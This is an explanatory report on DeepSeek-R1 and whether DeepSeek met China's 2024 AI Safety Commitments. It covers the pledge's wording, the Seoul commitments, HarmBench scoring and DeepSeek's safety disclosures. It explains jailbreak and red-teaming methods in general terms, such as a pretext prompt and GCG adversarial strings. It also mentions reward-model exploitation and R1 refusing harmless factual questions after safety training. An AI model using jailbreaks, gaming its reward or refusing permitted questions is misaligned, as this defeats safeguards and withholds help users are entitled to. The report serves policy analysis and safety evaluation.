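# DeepSeek-R1 and China's 2024 AI Safety Commitments: What DeepSeek Promised, Published and Tested

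## DeepSeek, R1 and the industry pledge

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* dates its founding to 2023, and Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* describes it as an arm of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It makes large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to generate new text, and anyone can download them. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a model for mathematics, programming and other work that requires multi-step reasoning. Just under four weeks earlier, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to test models before release and tell the public about their risks. R1 is therefore an early case for judging what the pledge meant in practice.

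### The model and its reception

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it gives an answer. A pair of markers separates the working from the answer, and a user of the downloaded model can read both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes how its researchers trained an existing general model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. For each question the model produced a group of attempts (sixteen in the main runs), a program scored them, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. The program compared final answers with known ones in mathematics and ran code against test cases in programming, but it did not assess the reasoning itself.

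The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. R1 is a cleaned-up version, with example conversations added to its training and a final round for helpfulness and harmlessness. In that round, the researchers scored both the reasoning and the answer for harm. This matters because a model can refuse in its answer after giving the harmful content in its reasoning.

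On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 on its website and through its programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model (DeepSeek, 2025). The same day, it published the model and a technical report under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. The company described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model from the American maker of ChatGPT, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments used to measure text).

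R1's price and openness startled people. American share prices fell, and MLex (2025) reported that shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, plummeted because DeepSeek had reportedly managed without the most powerful chips. The training cost became public in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put it at $294,000 for R1, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, while rivals probably spent tens of millions. By then, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In testimony to the US Congress, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich compared the moment to 1957, the year of Sputnik.

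Governments worried at first about how DeepSeek handled users' data. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* records that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices for this reason. The pledge and the attack tests address a different risk, that a model will help a user do harm.

### The pledge and the order of events

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) concludes from the wording shared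 by the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued the Chinese pledge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the AI safety and governance organisation Concordia AI, dates the signing to 24 December 2024 and notes that the pledge has no binding enforcement.

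| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments; DeepSeek does not |
| 24 December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, sign the AI Safety Commitments |
| 25–26 December 2024 | DeepSeek posts the weights of DeepSeek-V3, then announces the model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| Late January and February 2025 | Security researchers publish the first attack tests of R1 |
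| 15 March 2025 | CAICT's deadline for signatories to explain how they are carrying out the pledge |
| 17 September 2025 | *Nature* publishes the R1 paper, with safety material that referees had prompted |
| 26 November 2026 | Concordia AI publishes a safety assessment of the later model V4 Pro, which DeepSeek commissioned |
| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes a summary of its risk management policy |

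DeepSeek's first release after the signing was V3, which is less famous than R1. Willison came across its weights on 25 December, when they had no announcement or model card (the documentation that usually accompanies a model). Some people could already use V3 through DeepSeek's website and API. DeepSeek (2024) announced it on 26 December.

One can't infer much from V3, because a model of 671 billion parameters released the day after the signing must have finished its training, and most of whatever testing it had, before then. The promise to inform the public was easier to keep at short notice, since documentation can follow a release. R1 is a fairer test because DeepSeek had 27 days between signing and release. Even that is not long for a company that may have had to set up a safety team first, and CAICT gave the signatories until mid-March to describe their arrangements.

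The pledge is also separate from China's compulsory registration scheme, so registration does not show whether a company has kept the pledge. Rules from July 2023 require developers of public chatbots to register them with the government, a process that includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

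### Jailbreaks, and how testers count them

A harmless example can explain most of the vocabulary. Suppose a publisher sets up a chatbot to discuss a new detective novel and trains it never to name the murderer. If a reader asks who the murderer is, the chatbot politely declines, which testers call a refusal. Another reader claims to be the proofreader and asks the chatbot to copy out the last page so she can check the commas. If it does, her message was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A careful publisher would pay people to try such tricks before the launch, a practice called red-teaming. Software can also do this by writing and revising prompts automatically.

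If the red team sends a hundred such messages and thirty of them bring out the name, the attack success rate is 30 percent. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the forbidden behaviour, *g* the attack method and *f* the model under attack. The method produces *N* prompts, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The model answers each with at most *T* tokens, and the judge *c* gives a 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and a 0 otherwise. The rate is the average of these scores.

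Each of these letters stands for something the tester has to choose. Some testers count an attack as successful if any one of several prompts gets through, which raises the rate steeply. If a single try works one time in ten, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed about 65 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of *T*, the length of the answer, could alone shift the rates in earlier studies by up to 30 percent, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. That limit suits an ordinary chatbot, but a reasoning model can use hundreds or thousands of tokens on its working and might not have reached its answer by then. Anyone who tests R1 therefore has to decide how long to let it run and whether the judge should read the working too.

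The judge is usually another language model, because reading thousands of answers by hand is impractical, and it makes mistakes. A crude judge that looks only for an apology in the first line will count an answer as a refusal even if the bot apologises and then gives the forbidden information. When Mazeika and colleagues tested existing judges on answers of that kind, on harmless paragraphs and on answers about unrelated harms, many did badly.

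### Open weights and the hosted service

The publisher can also filter the bot's messages, blocking any that contain the murderer's name before they reach readers. Mazeika and colleagues call this a system-level defence, as opposed to a model-level defence such as training the bot to refuse.

The filter protects only people who use the publisher's own site. A hosted service is a model that the developer runs in its own app or API, with whatever filters it adds. Open weights are a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, published as files for anyone to download. A person who downloads them gets the trained-in refusals without the filter, and can retrain the model to refuse less. The developer cannot recall the copies. Few people will download and retrain the full model at home (the V3 files took up 687.9 gigabytes), but a company or university can, and DeepSeek also published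 six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1.

DeepSeek now draws this distinction itself. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that under the December 2026 policy the company will switch off the service's guardrails when testing every model it plans to publish, because the guardrails are not released with the weights. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that V4 Pro, a later model, broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through a guarded API.

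A success rate for "DeepSeek" means little unless the reader knows whether the testers attacked the published weights or the hosted service. The published weights do not change, so another laboratory can repeat the test a year later, whereas a company can change its hosted service at any time.

### HarmBench

To compare models, testers need a common list of things to ask for. HarmBench is one such list. Mazeika and colleagues drew on the usage policies of four AI companies to write 510 "behaviours", requests that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry out. Of these, 110 come with an image and have no use against a text-only model like R1. The other 400 divide as follows:

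- 200 standard requests, which stand alone, in the manner of older test sets.
- 100 contextual requests, which come with a passage of background. One supplies a voter's profile and asks for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes.
- 100 copyright requests, which ask for the text of protected works.

HarmBench includes contextual requests because a search engine can already answer many of the older ones. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on Google with each of twenty requests from three sets, and could satisfy 50 percent of those from AdvBench, 55 percent of those from MaliciousInstruct and none of HarmBench's contextual ones. Models also comply with contextual requests more often, a point that *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats. Copyright requests succeed less often, partly because the judging is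 stricter. A program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer, so a model that can't recite the book passes. Two testers who both report "HarmBench results" may therefore have measured different things if one used only the standard requests and the other used all 400.

The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 model to judge everything except copyright. This judge counts an answer as a success for the attacker if the model being tested plainly tried to comply, even if the content is wrong. In the detective example, a bot that names the wrong character still fails the test. The researchers chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its skill. A high success rate therefore shows that a model will attempt harmful tasks, but HarmBench does not test whether its instructions would work.

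The researchers ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and every model did poorly against at least one method. Even against Llama 2 13B, among the most robust models they tested, an attack called GCG succeeded 30.2 percent of the time. GCG uses the model's own weights to compute a string of text that makes the model more likely to comply. Any figure for R1 therefore needs to be compared with other models' results under the same attack.

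### What would keep or break the pledge

In the text that the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) issued, the companies mainly promised to have experts red-team a model before release and to inform the public of its risks. They did not promise a model that nobody can jailbreak. The clearest breach would be to release a model without testing it or without describing its risks. A company that tested its model thoroughly, disclosed even serious weaknesses and released it anyway would have kept both of these promises.

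The attack tests are the most striking evidence about R1, but they are only indirect evidence about whether DeepSeek kept the pledge. If old and simple jailbreaks work nearly every time, it is hard to believe that a competent red team examined the model and that anyone acted on its findings, but that is an inference about what happened inside the company. The tests are more directly relevant to another promise, to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", although people will disagree about what is appropriate.

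Disclosure is much easier to check than testing, because anyone can read what DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025, while testing may leave no public trace. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. It gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing. If the report is right, DeepSeek may have done more of what it promised than outsiders could see, while falling short on openness. Evaluations that DeepSeek published later can show how R1 behaves, but they are evidence of testing before release only if they establish when the tests took place. How much outsiders can check depends on the wording of the six commitments.

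## What the six commitments say and how far they can be checked

The pledge's six commitments run to roughly 400 words in English. In the preamble, the companies call the text their "code of conduct" and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". But they did not have to give those stakeholders the means to check compliance, and some of the promises concern things that only the companies' own staff can see.

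The most accessible English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance text, in the AI policy database AGORA, can mislead in two ways. It is dated 1 December 2024, probably as a placeholder for the month, while Concordia AI gives 24 December. The earlier date would put 50 days between DeepSeek's signing and the release of R1 instead of 27. The companies presumably saw the wording before the alliance announced it, so 27 days is the minimum notice DeepSeek had. AGORA also lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd.", a literal translation of its Chinese name. Both Concordia AI and Singer count DeepSeek among the seventeen signatories.

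The Chinese wording sometimes resolves ambiguities in the English. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, carried an updated text from July 2025 in both languages. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the first five commitments had not changed since December 2024.

### Safety teams, baselines and open-source releases

Under the first commitment, each company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team to assess risks, and manages those risks from development to deployment. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines", the minimum standards it will hold itself to. The Chinese phrase is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", and each company decides what its own needs are.

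An outsider can see almost none of this. A company with no safety team would plainly have failed, but only its employees would know, or CAICT if it asked. The company also does not have to publish its baselines, and if it doesn't, no outsider can show that a model fell below them.

The first commitment also includes a promise to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which is the part of it that matters most for R1. In the Chinese text, the companies promise to take corresponding measures when they open-source a model, so the duty applies to the release itself. The text doesn't list any measures. A developer might train the model to refuse harmful requests, remove dangerous material from the training data, test the model without the hosted service's filter, publish a separate filter for others to run, or withhold the weights of a model that fails its tests. A developer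 that did only the first of these could say it had taken appropriate measures, but a critic could reply that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

However well it works, DeepSeek's risk control system doesn't seem to count towards this promise, because a filter around the hosted service does nothing for a downloaded copy. The think tank CAICT itself acknowledges in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), its report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, that simple back-end protections are hard to apply to open-source models.

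Publishing weights with no safety training and no warning would be a clear failure. DeepSeek gave R1 a final round of training for harmlessness, so it took at least one measure. Whether this measure was appropriate depends on how well it worked and on what else was practical in January 2025.

### Testing before release

The second commitment is more definite. The companies promise that "dedicated simulation and red-teaming experts" will test their models "prior to their release or update". The text has no general deadline, but this testing is due before each release, with no grace period for new signatories. The word "update" extends the duty to later versions, including a new model that a company puts behind an existing API without announcing it.

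The English version says the experts test "rigorously", but the Chinese version has no such word and requires only that a professional team red-team the model before release. A limited test by qualified people might satisfy the Chinese wording. In the fuller account of good practice in CAICT's 2025 report, a professional security team designs attacks from an attacker's point of view, tries to extract information and push the model past its ethical limits, and looks for weaknesses that emerge over several turns of conversation. CAICT wrote this about a year after the pledge, so it isn't one of the terms DeepSeek signed, but it suggests what the drafters would regard as a serious effort. A team working that way would surely try the well-known jailbreaks first.

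For large models, companies are to concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities mostly concern whether a model is dependable at work. The list omits weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, which is a little surprising. Red-teaming implies an adversary, so misuse is in scope, but a company could spend most of its testing budget on whether the model gives sound legal advice and still claim to have followed the text. Attack tests such as HarmBench are therefore relevant to the red-teaming promise, but much less so to the listed priorities.

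Under the compulsory registration scheme, the developer tests the model against a bank of questions and gives regulators access before launch, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024. A signatory might also point to this testing, but a fixed list of questions is a poor substitute for experts who change their approach when the model refuses.

The companies did not promise to publish their red-teaming results, or even to announce that a test had taken place. A company would clearly break the commitment by releasing a model without any red-teaming, but proving this would take an admission, a leak or dated internal documents.

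### Data and infrastructure

The third commitment covers data. The companies promise to watch for poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to corrupt what the model learns. They also promise to encrypt users' data and control access to it. The fourth covers the machines and software that run the models. It includes penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and a plan for responding to incidents.

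Outsiders mostly learn about these security precautions when they fail. A leak is still weak evidence that a company broke its commitment, because a company can encrypt everything, test regularly and still lose data to a skilled intruder. A stronger case would require evidence that the company had no access controls or no incident plan before the leak.

In the Chinese text, the companies promise that their models will not unlawfully reveal trade secrets, users' private information or the documents users upload. The English wording, "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", could easily be misread as a promise that the models will not produce forbidden content. A jailbreak that extracts another customer's files would be directly relevant to this commitment, but one that extracts instructions for a weapon would not.

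The data commitment does not cover where a company stores data or which authorities may demand it, so the bans on DeepSeek's app in Italy and elsewhere do not show that DeepSeek broke it.

Open weights complicate the infrastructure commitment too, because many of the machines running the model belong to other people. CAICT gives the example of Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. When people used it to host DeepSeek models privately, by default it left a network port open without checking who was connecting, so a stranger could reach sensitive material or disable the service. The commitment is most naturally read as requiring DeepSeek to secure its own deployments, and no signatory has promised to secure those run by others.

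### Transparency and safety research

Under the fifth commitment, the companies promise to disclose how they govern safety, to describe each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, and to inform the public of potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". The Chinese text is slightly firmer, using "publicly disclose" where the English has "provide clear information" about the model. A company that releases a model without publishing anything about its risks anywhere has failed to meet this commitment.

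This promise is easy to meet. The words "or others" allow almost any channel, and there is no minimum content. One line in the terms of service warning that answers may be wrong would literally inform the public of a potential risk. But the promise also covers limitations. If a company knew from its own tests that simple jailbreaks nearly always worked, and warned users only about factual mistakes, it would be leaving out the limitation that matters most to anyone building a public product on the model. It would struggle to defend that as disclosure.

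Where a warning appears matters for an open-weight model. People who use DeepSeek's app or API accept a service agreement, but a hospital that downloads R1 under the MIT licence and runs it on its own computers does not. Its engineers may read only the documentation that comes with the weights. A warning in either the service agreement or the documentation would satisfy the commitment's wording, but on any sensible view of its purpose, the warning should reach the people who run the model without DeepSeek's filter.

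Disclosing "governance measures" also reveals much less than disclosing test results. A company can report that it has a red team without reporting how often the red team succeeded.

In the sixth commitment, on safety research, the companies promise to study the risks of new applications such as agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) and "embodied intelligence" (mainly robots). They also promise to share their findings "with the public transparently", which is the closest the pledge comes to a duty to publish results. Anyone can look for the papers, but the commitment sets no amount or deadline, so only a long silence would count as a failure. If the *South China Morning Post* was right about DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation, and if in-house testing counts as research, keeping the findings private fits poorly with this promise.

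### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) makes some of the same promises in very similar words. Its signatories also promise red-teaming, public reports of what their models can and cannot do, and research on the risks to society. The two sets of commitments differ mainly on what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

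| | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general | Only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| Deadline | None in the text | A published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Risk limits | Each company's own baselines, which it may keep private | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
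| If a model exceeds the limit | No stated consequence | The company stops unless it can bring the risk back below the threshold |
| Role of outsiders | General "oversight" | The company explains what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk |
| Open-source releases | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific clause |
| Penalties | None | None |

A threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. If a developer promises not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with making a biological weapon, and testers later find that its model does so, they can show that the developer broke its promise. The Seoul text includes the principle that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The Chinese pledge contains nothing comparable, so a signatory could red-team a model, find alarming results, inform the public and still release it without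 breaking the pledge. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the political climate rather than stated by the drafters.

The Seoul commitments also have gaps. They don't explicitly require companies to publish the results of each test, and they let companies withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk. A developer can also argue that its model is too weak to count as "frontier", an argument that isn't available under the Chinese text. Singer adds that the Chinese commitments are more comprehensive on data and infrastructure.

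The Seoul commitments require signatories to publish a safety framework, so outsiders can easily count those that haven't. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by December 2025 had published one. None of the twelve was Chinese. Zhipu had signed in Seoul, and MLex reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and called compliance elsewhere patchy. All three Chinese companies had also signed the domestic pledge, and the more exact wording of the Seoul commitments evidently did not make them comply.

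DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it promised less than Zhipu did, but it did not break a promise when it released R1 without publishing thresholds.

### Who stands behind the pledge

The AIIA issued the pledge, but CAICT says it drafted the text. CAICT also supplies the alliance's secretariat, and its head, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. The industry ministry guides the alliance as well. Singer describes this as implicit government backing, which gives the promises more weight than a purely private declaration would have in China.

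CAICT is also better placed than most to check the commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes CAICT's central role in setting AI standards and evaluating models. In April 2024, CAICT and the AIIA launched a safety benchmark that covers data security, ethics and prohibited content. CAICT later asked the signatories to send it details by March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation, so that it could compile good practice. It pointed to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. Concordia AI took the request as a sign of serious intent.

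But CAICT wrote the pledge, promotes it abroad and works closely with the companies, so it is hardly an independent examiner. In the preface to its 2025 report, it thanked four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their guidance and support. A year after DeepSeek released R1, the report described tests to verify companies' disclosures as something the industry could do in future.

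Singer takes the pledge seriously mainly because, in Singer's account, earlier AIIA work became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. If the new pledge also leads to binding rules, companies have a reason to build their safety teams early, and a vague phrase such as "appropriate safety measures" may acquire a legal definition.

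One precedent does not establish a pattern, though. CAICT's 2025 report still discusses the pledge under industry practice, separately from regulation. But according to the report, CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard with specific requirements for safety organisation and risk control, which overlaps with the first commitment. This gives Singer's view some support, though a standard can also stay voluntary. Even a binding rule adopted later would not make the December 2024 promise a legal duty for R1.

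### Is the pledge definite enough to break?

The pledge can reasonably be read as a statement of direction rather than a set of promises that R1 could have broken. Its verbs mostly describe effort, such as "enhance", "improve" and "advance". The qualifiers leave the standard to the company, and no body is responsible for ruling on complaints. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI called the timelines for carrying out the pledge "undefined". In the preamble, the companies also promise to "continuously improve and refine" their approach, so a company that had done very little by January 2025 could say that it was at the start of a long process.

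This argument works well for the research commitment and most of the first one, since a company can build a team or a research programme gradually. It is weaker for testing and disclosure, because the companies tied those promises to particular models. Red-teaming a model six months after its release does not fulfil a promise to test it beforehand, and a user who downloads it on the first day needs the warning then. The text does not literally require documentation at release, but a long delay defeats the purpose of disclosure. Elmgren and colleagues treat compliance with such commitments as a key indicator of how seriously Chinese developers take safety, which makes sense only if someone can tell whether a developer has complied.

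The more persuasive view is that outsiders can judge whether DeepSeek met the pledge's minimum requirements, but very little beyond that. The minimum is some red-teaming before each release and some public account of the model's risks. The rest depends on words like "appropriate", which are open to argument. A critic who finds DeepSeek's efforts inadequate should say by what standard, since the pledge doesn't set one.

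## What DeepSeek published about safety when it released R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report, a model card and a licence, and users of its app and API accepted separate terms of use. In these documents, DeepSeek described one round of safety training for R1 and banned some misuse of its hosted service. It reported no safety tests or red-teaming, and it gave no advice about misuse to people who run the weights.

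### The preprint and the model card

DeepSeek also posted the technical report as a preprint, which now has two easily confused versions. The January 2025 version had no safety report, and its section on limitations listed problems such as mixed languages, sensitivity to the wording of prompts and small gains in software engineering, but no safety problems. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a safety report and adds warnings that a jailbreak can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that further training can compromise a public model's protections.

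The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* has scores on 20 benchmarks, none of which measures whether the model will help with something harmful. DeepSeek advised people who run the model themselves only on performance. For example, it recommended a range for the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to prevent endless repetition. Even the later copy of the card on Dell's portal, which may include edits made after the release, has no safety section.

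DeepSeek's recommendation to run R1 without a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation, could make the model harder to deploy safely. A hospital, for example, would normally use a system prompt to tell its chatbot what not to discuss. It could put the same rules in each user's message, as DeepSeek suggests, but it might also want a filter, and DeepSeek gave no guidance on filters.

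### How DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse

DeepSeek released R1 without a safety report. A short passage in its January preprint describes the safety training, which took place in the last stage of reinforcement learning, but gives no figures for the safety data.

The *Nature* paper and the revised preprint supplied the details. The researchers assembled 106,000 prompts, each with a model's answer and a label of "safe" or "unsafe". They used these to train a safety reward model, a second model that reads an answer and gives it a score. In the last stage, the total score for each of R1's attempts at a question was

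$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic. The last rewards R1 for keeping to one language. Safety is part of the middle term, which applies to general questions. The researchers assigned each general question to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and the matching reward model scored the answer. Answers to questions in the helpfulness set therefore got no safety score. This could matter for jailbreaks, because many of them disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one, such as a request for a scene in a novel.

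The safety training was also brief. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the researchers used the general questions only in the final 400, because longer training against a reward model can teach a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier stage, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions in total. The pool held 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness, so R1 probably practised on only a fraction of the harmlessness questions. The harmlessness questions were all in Chinese or English. DeepSeek did not say whether any were jailbreaks, and did not publish the guidelines that defined "unsafe".

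The January preprint mentions safety in one other place, to explain why R1 scored lower than the older V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. R1 scored 63.7 percent and V3 scored 68.0. The researchers wrote that R1 tended to refuse some questions after "safety RL" and could have scored over 70 percent without this training.

This side effect is odd because few factual quiz questions are dangerous to answer. R1 scored higher than V3 on the English SimpleQA, 30.1 percent to 24.9 percent. A plausible explanation is that the training taught R1 to avoid politically sensitive subjects, as Chinese regulators expect of public chatbots, but DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused. If so, part of what DeepSeek meant by "harmlessness" was avoiding these subjects, which has little to do with the requests in HarmBench.

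The lost accuracy was also the only effect of safety training that DeepSeek quantified at release. The company gave an approximate figure for that loss but did not report how much less often R1 helped with harmful requests after the training. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford's research centre CRFM, gave DeepSeek a point for disclosing that it had used reinforcement learning to reduce risks, but no point for the method's effectiveness, which it had not disclosed.

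### R1-Zero and the smaller models

Only R1 went through the harmlessness stage. DeepSeek released seven other models with it, including R1-Zero, which it had trained only to get answers right and put them in the required format. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's weights under the same MIT licence, and the only problems listed in the model card were with the model's writing.

R1-Zero therefore had neither harmlessness training nor a safety warning, which makes it the weakest part of the release when judged against the promise of "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". In DeepSeek's defence, developers routinely publish base models that haven't been trained to refuse requests, and R1-Zero is awkward to use. It scored 46.6 percent on a test of following instructions, while R1 scored 83.3 percent. But it did slightly better than R1 on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level biology,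 physics and chemistry, scoring 75.8 percent to R1's 71.5. Someone who wanted scientific help without refusals might well have tolerated its poor writing.

The other six, the ones ordinary people can run at home, were smaller models that imitate R1. DeepSeek made them by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on 800,000 examples. It did no reinforcement learning on them, so any tendency to refuse harmful requests had to come from the examples or the original model. DeepSeek published their scores in mathematics, science and programming, but no test of whether they still refused such requests.

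### The licence and the terms of use

DeepSeek's earlier model licence, the *DeepSeek License Agreement* (DeepSeek, 2023), prohibited military use, the exploitation of minors, harassment and false information meant to harm others, among other things. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, links this text to V3, whose weights DeepSeek posted the day after the pledge.

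R1 came out less than four weeks later without these restrictions. Its MIT licence lets people use the model "without restriction" and disclaims any warranty. DeepSeek presented the change as good news in its announcement, under the heading "License Update!".

The old licence could do little to stop deliberate misuse, because it would not deter a fraudster and DeepSeek could hardly have policed millions of downloads. But it made clear to companies that some uses were off limits, and it gave DeepSeek a legal basis for acting against a business that ignored it. DeepSeek replaced it with the MIT licence, a standard choice for open-source software, just after promising to take appropriate measures, and added no other safeguard for people who run the weights.

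The consumer terms for DeepSeek's hosted service prohibited "dangerous purposes" with serious effects on health, society or the economy, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek legal considerations for enterprise users* (2025). Users had to check the output's accuracy and bear the legal risk. The firm found little public information about DeepSeek's guardrails and was unsure whether DeepSeek had any. It also noted that a vague clause on unfair competition could be read as a ban on benchmarking, which would be a problem for outside testers.

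DeepSeek (2025) described its product as "neutral, basic model technology services" in its terms for companies that build on the API, which date from the day of R1's release. The terms made these customers responsible for managing their users and required them to set up monitoring and emergency measures against misuse. This division of work is reasonable, but customers need to know how often the model gives harmful answers to decide how much monitoring to set up, and DeepSeek published no such figure.

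### What other developers published

OpenAI's o1 is the obvious comparison, because DeepSeek advertised R1 as its equal. OpenAI published the *o1 System Card* on 5 December 2024, the day it released the full model. In it, OpenAI reported how o1 responded to known jailbreaks, described testing by outside red teams and rated the model a "medium" risk for help with weapons of mass destruction and for persuasion. OpenAI also did not release o1's weights, so it could still add filters or withdraw the model if the tests had missed something. DeepSeek could not do this for downloaded copies of R1, which gave it more reason to warn people in advance.

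Developers of open-weight models had published safety material too. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described red-teaming and tests of whether its model helped people plan cyber, chemical or biological attacks. It also released Llama Guard, a filter that others could run alongside the model. Alibaba, which signed the Chinese pledge, did far less for QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from November 2024. But Alibaba did warn on the model card that the model needed stronger safety measures and that people should be careful when deploying it, and DeepSeek gave no such brief warning for R1.

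During 2025, however, several companies that had signed the Seoul commitments also released models before they published a safety report, or without one.

| Model | Developer | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | Same day |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 17 September 2025, almost eight months later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | 16 April 2025, three weeks later |
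| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, six weeks later |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its own system card, saying the model was not at the frontier and did not need one. Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was short. These companies had signed more exact promises than DeepSeek had, so R1's missing report cannot be explained by a distinctly Chinese attitude to safety. R1 still compares badly with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, because its users waited much longer for a report and could download the weights in the meantime.

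### What the missing report shows

The gap in the documents is direct evidence about whether DeepSeek kept its transparency commitment. DeepSeek described R1's capabilities well. According to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek promised in its press release to fully disclose R1's training techniques to encourage open exchange. That openness makes it hard for DeepSeek to cite commercial secrecy as a reason for leaving out a paragraph on jailbreaks.

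DeepSeek can claim to have kept its promise on risks only in a literal sense, because its API terms mentioned misuse and disclaimed the accuracy of the output. Those terms did not reach people who downloaded the weights, and they did not describe how R1 itself behaved, so DeepSeek fell short of the promise's purpose in January 2025. The announcement of R1 does not mention the pledge or safety.

The same gap is much weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek tested R1. The pledge did not require companies to publish red-team results, so DeepSeek could have tested R1 thoroughly and still released the same documents. Its labelled data shows that somebody had thought about which answers were unsafe, and the remark about Chinese SimpleQA suggests that the researchers compared versions of R1 with and without safety training, but neither activity amounts to red-teaming.

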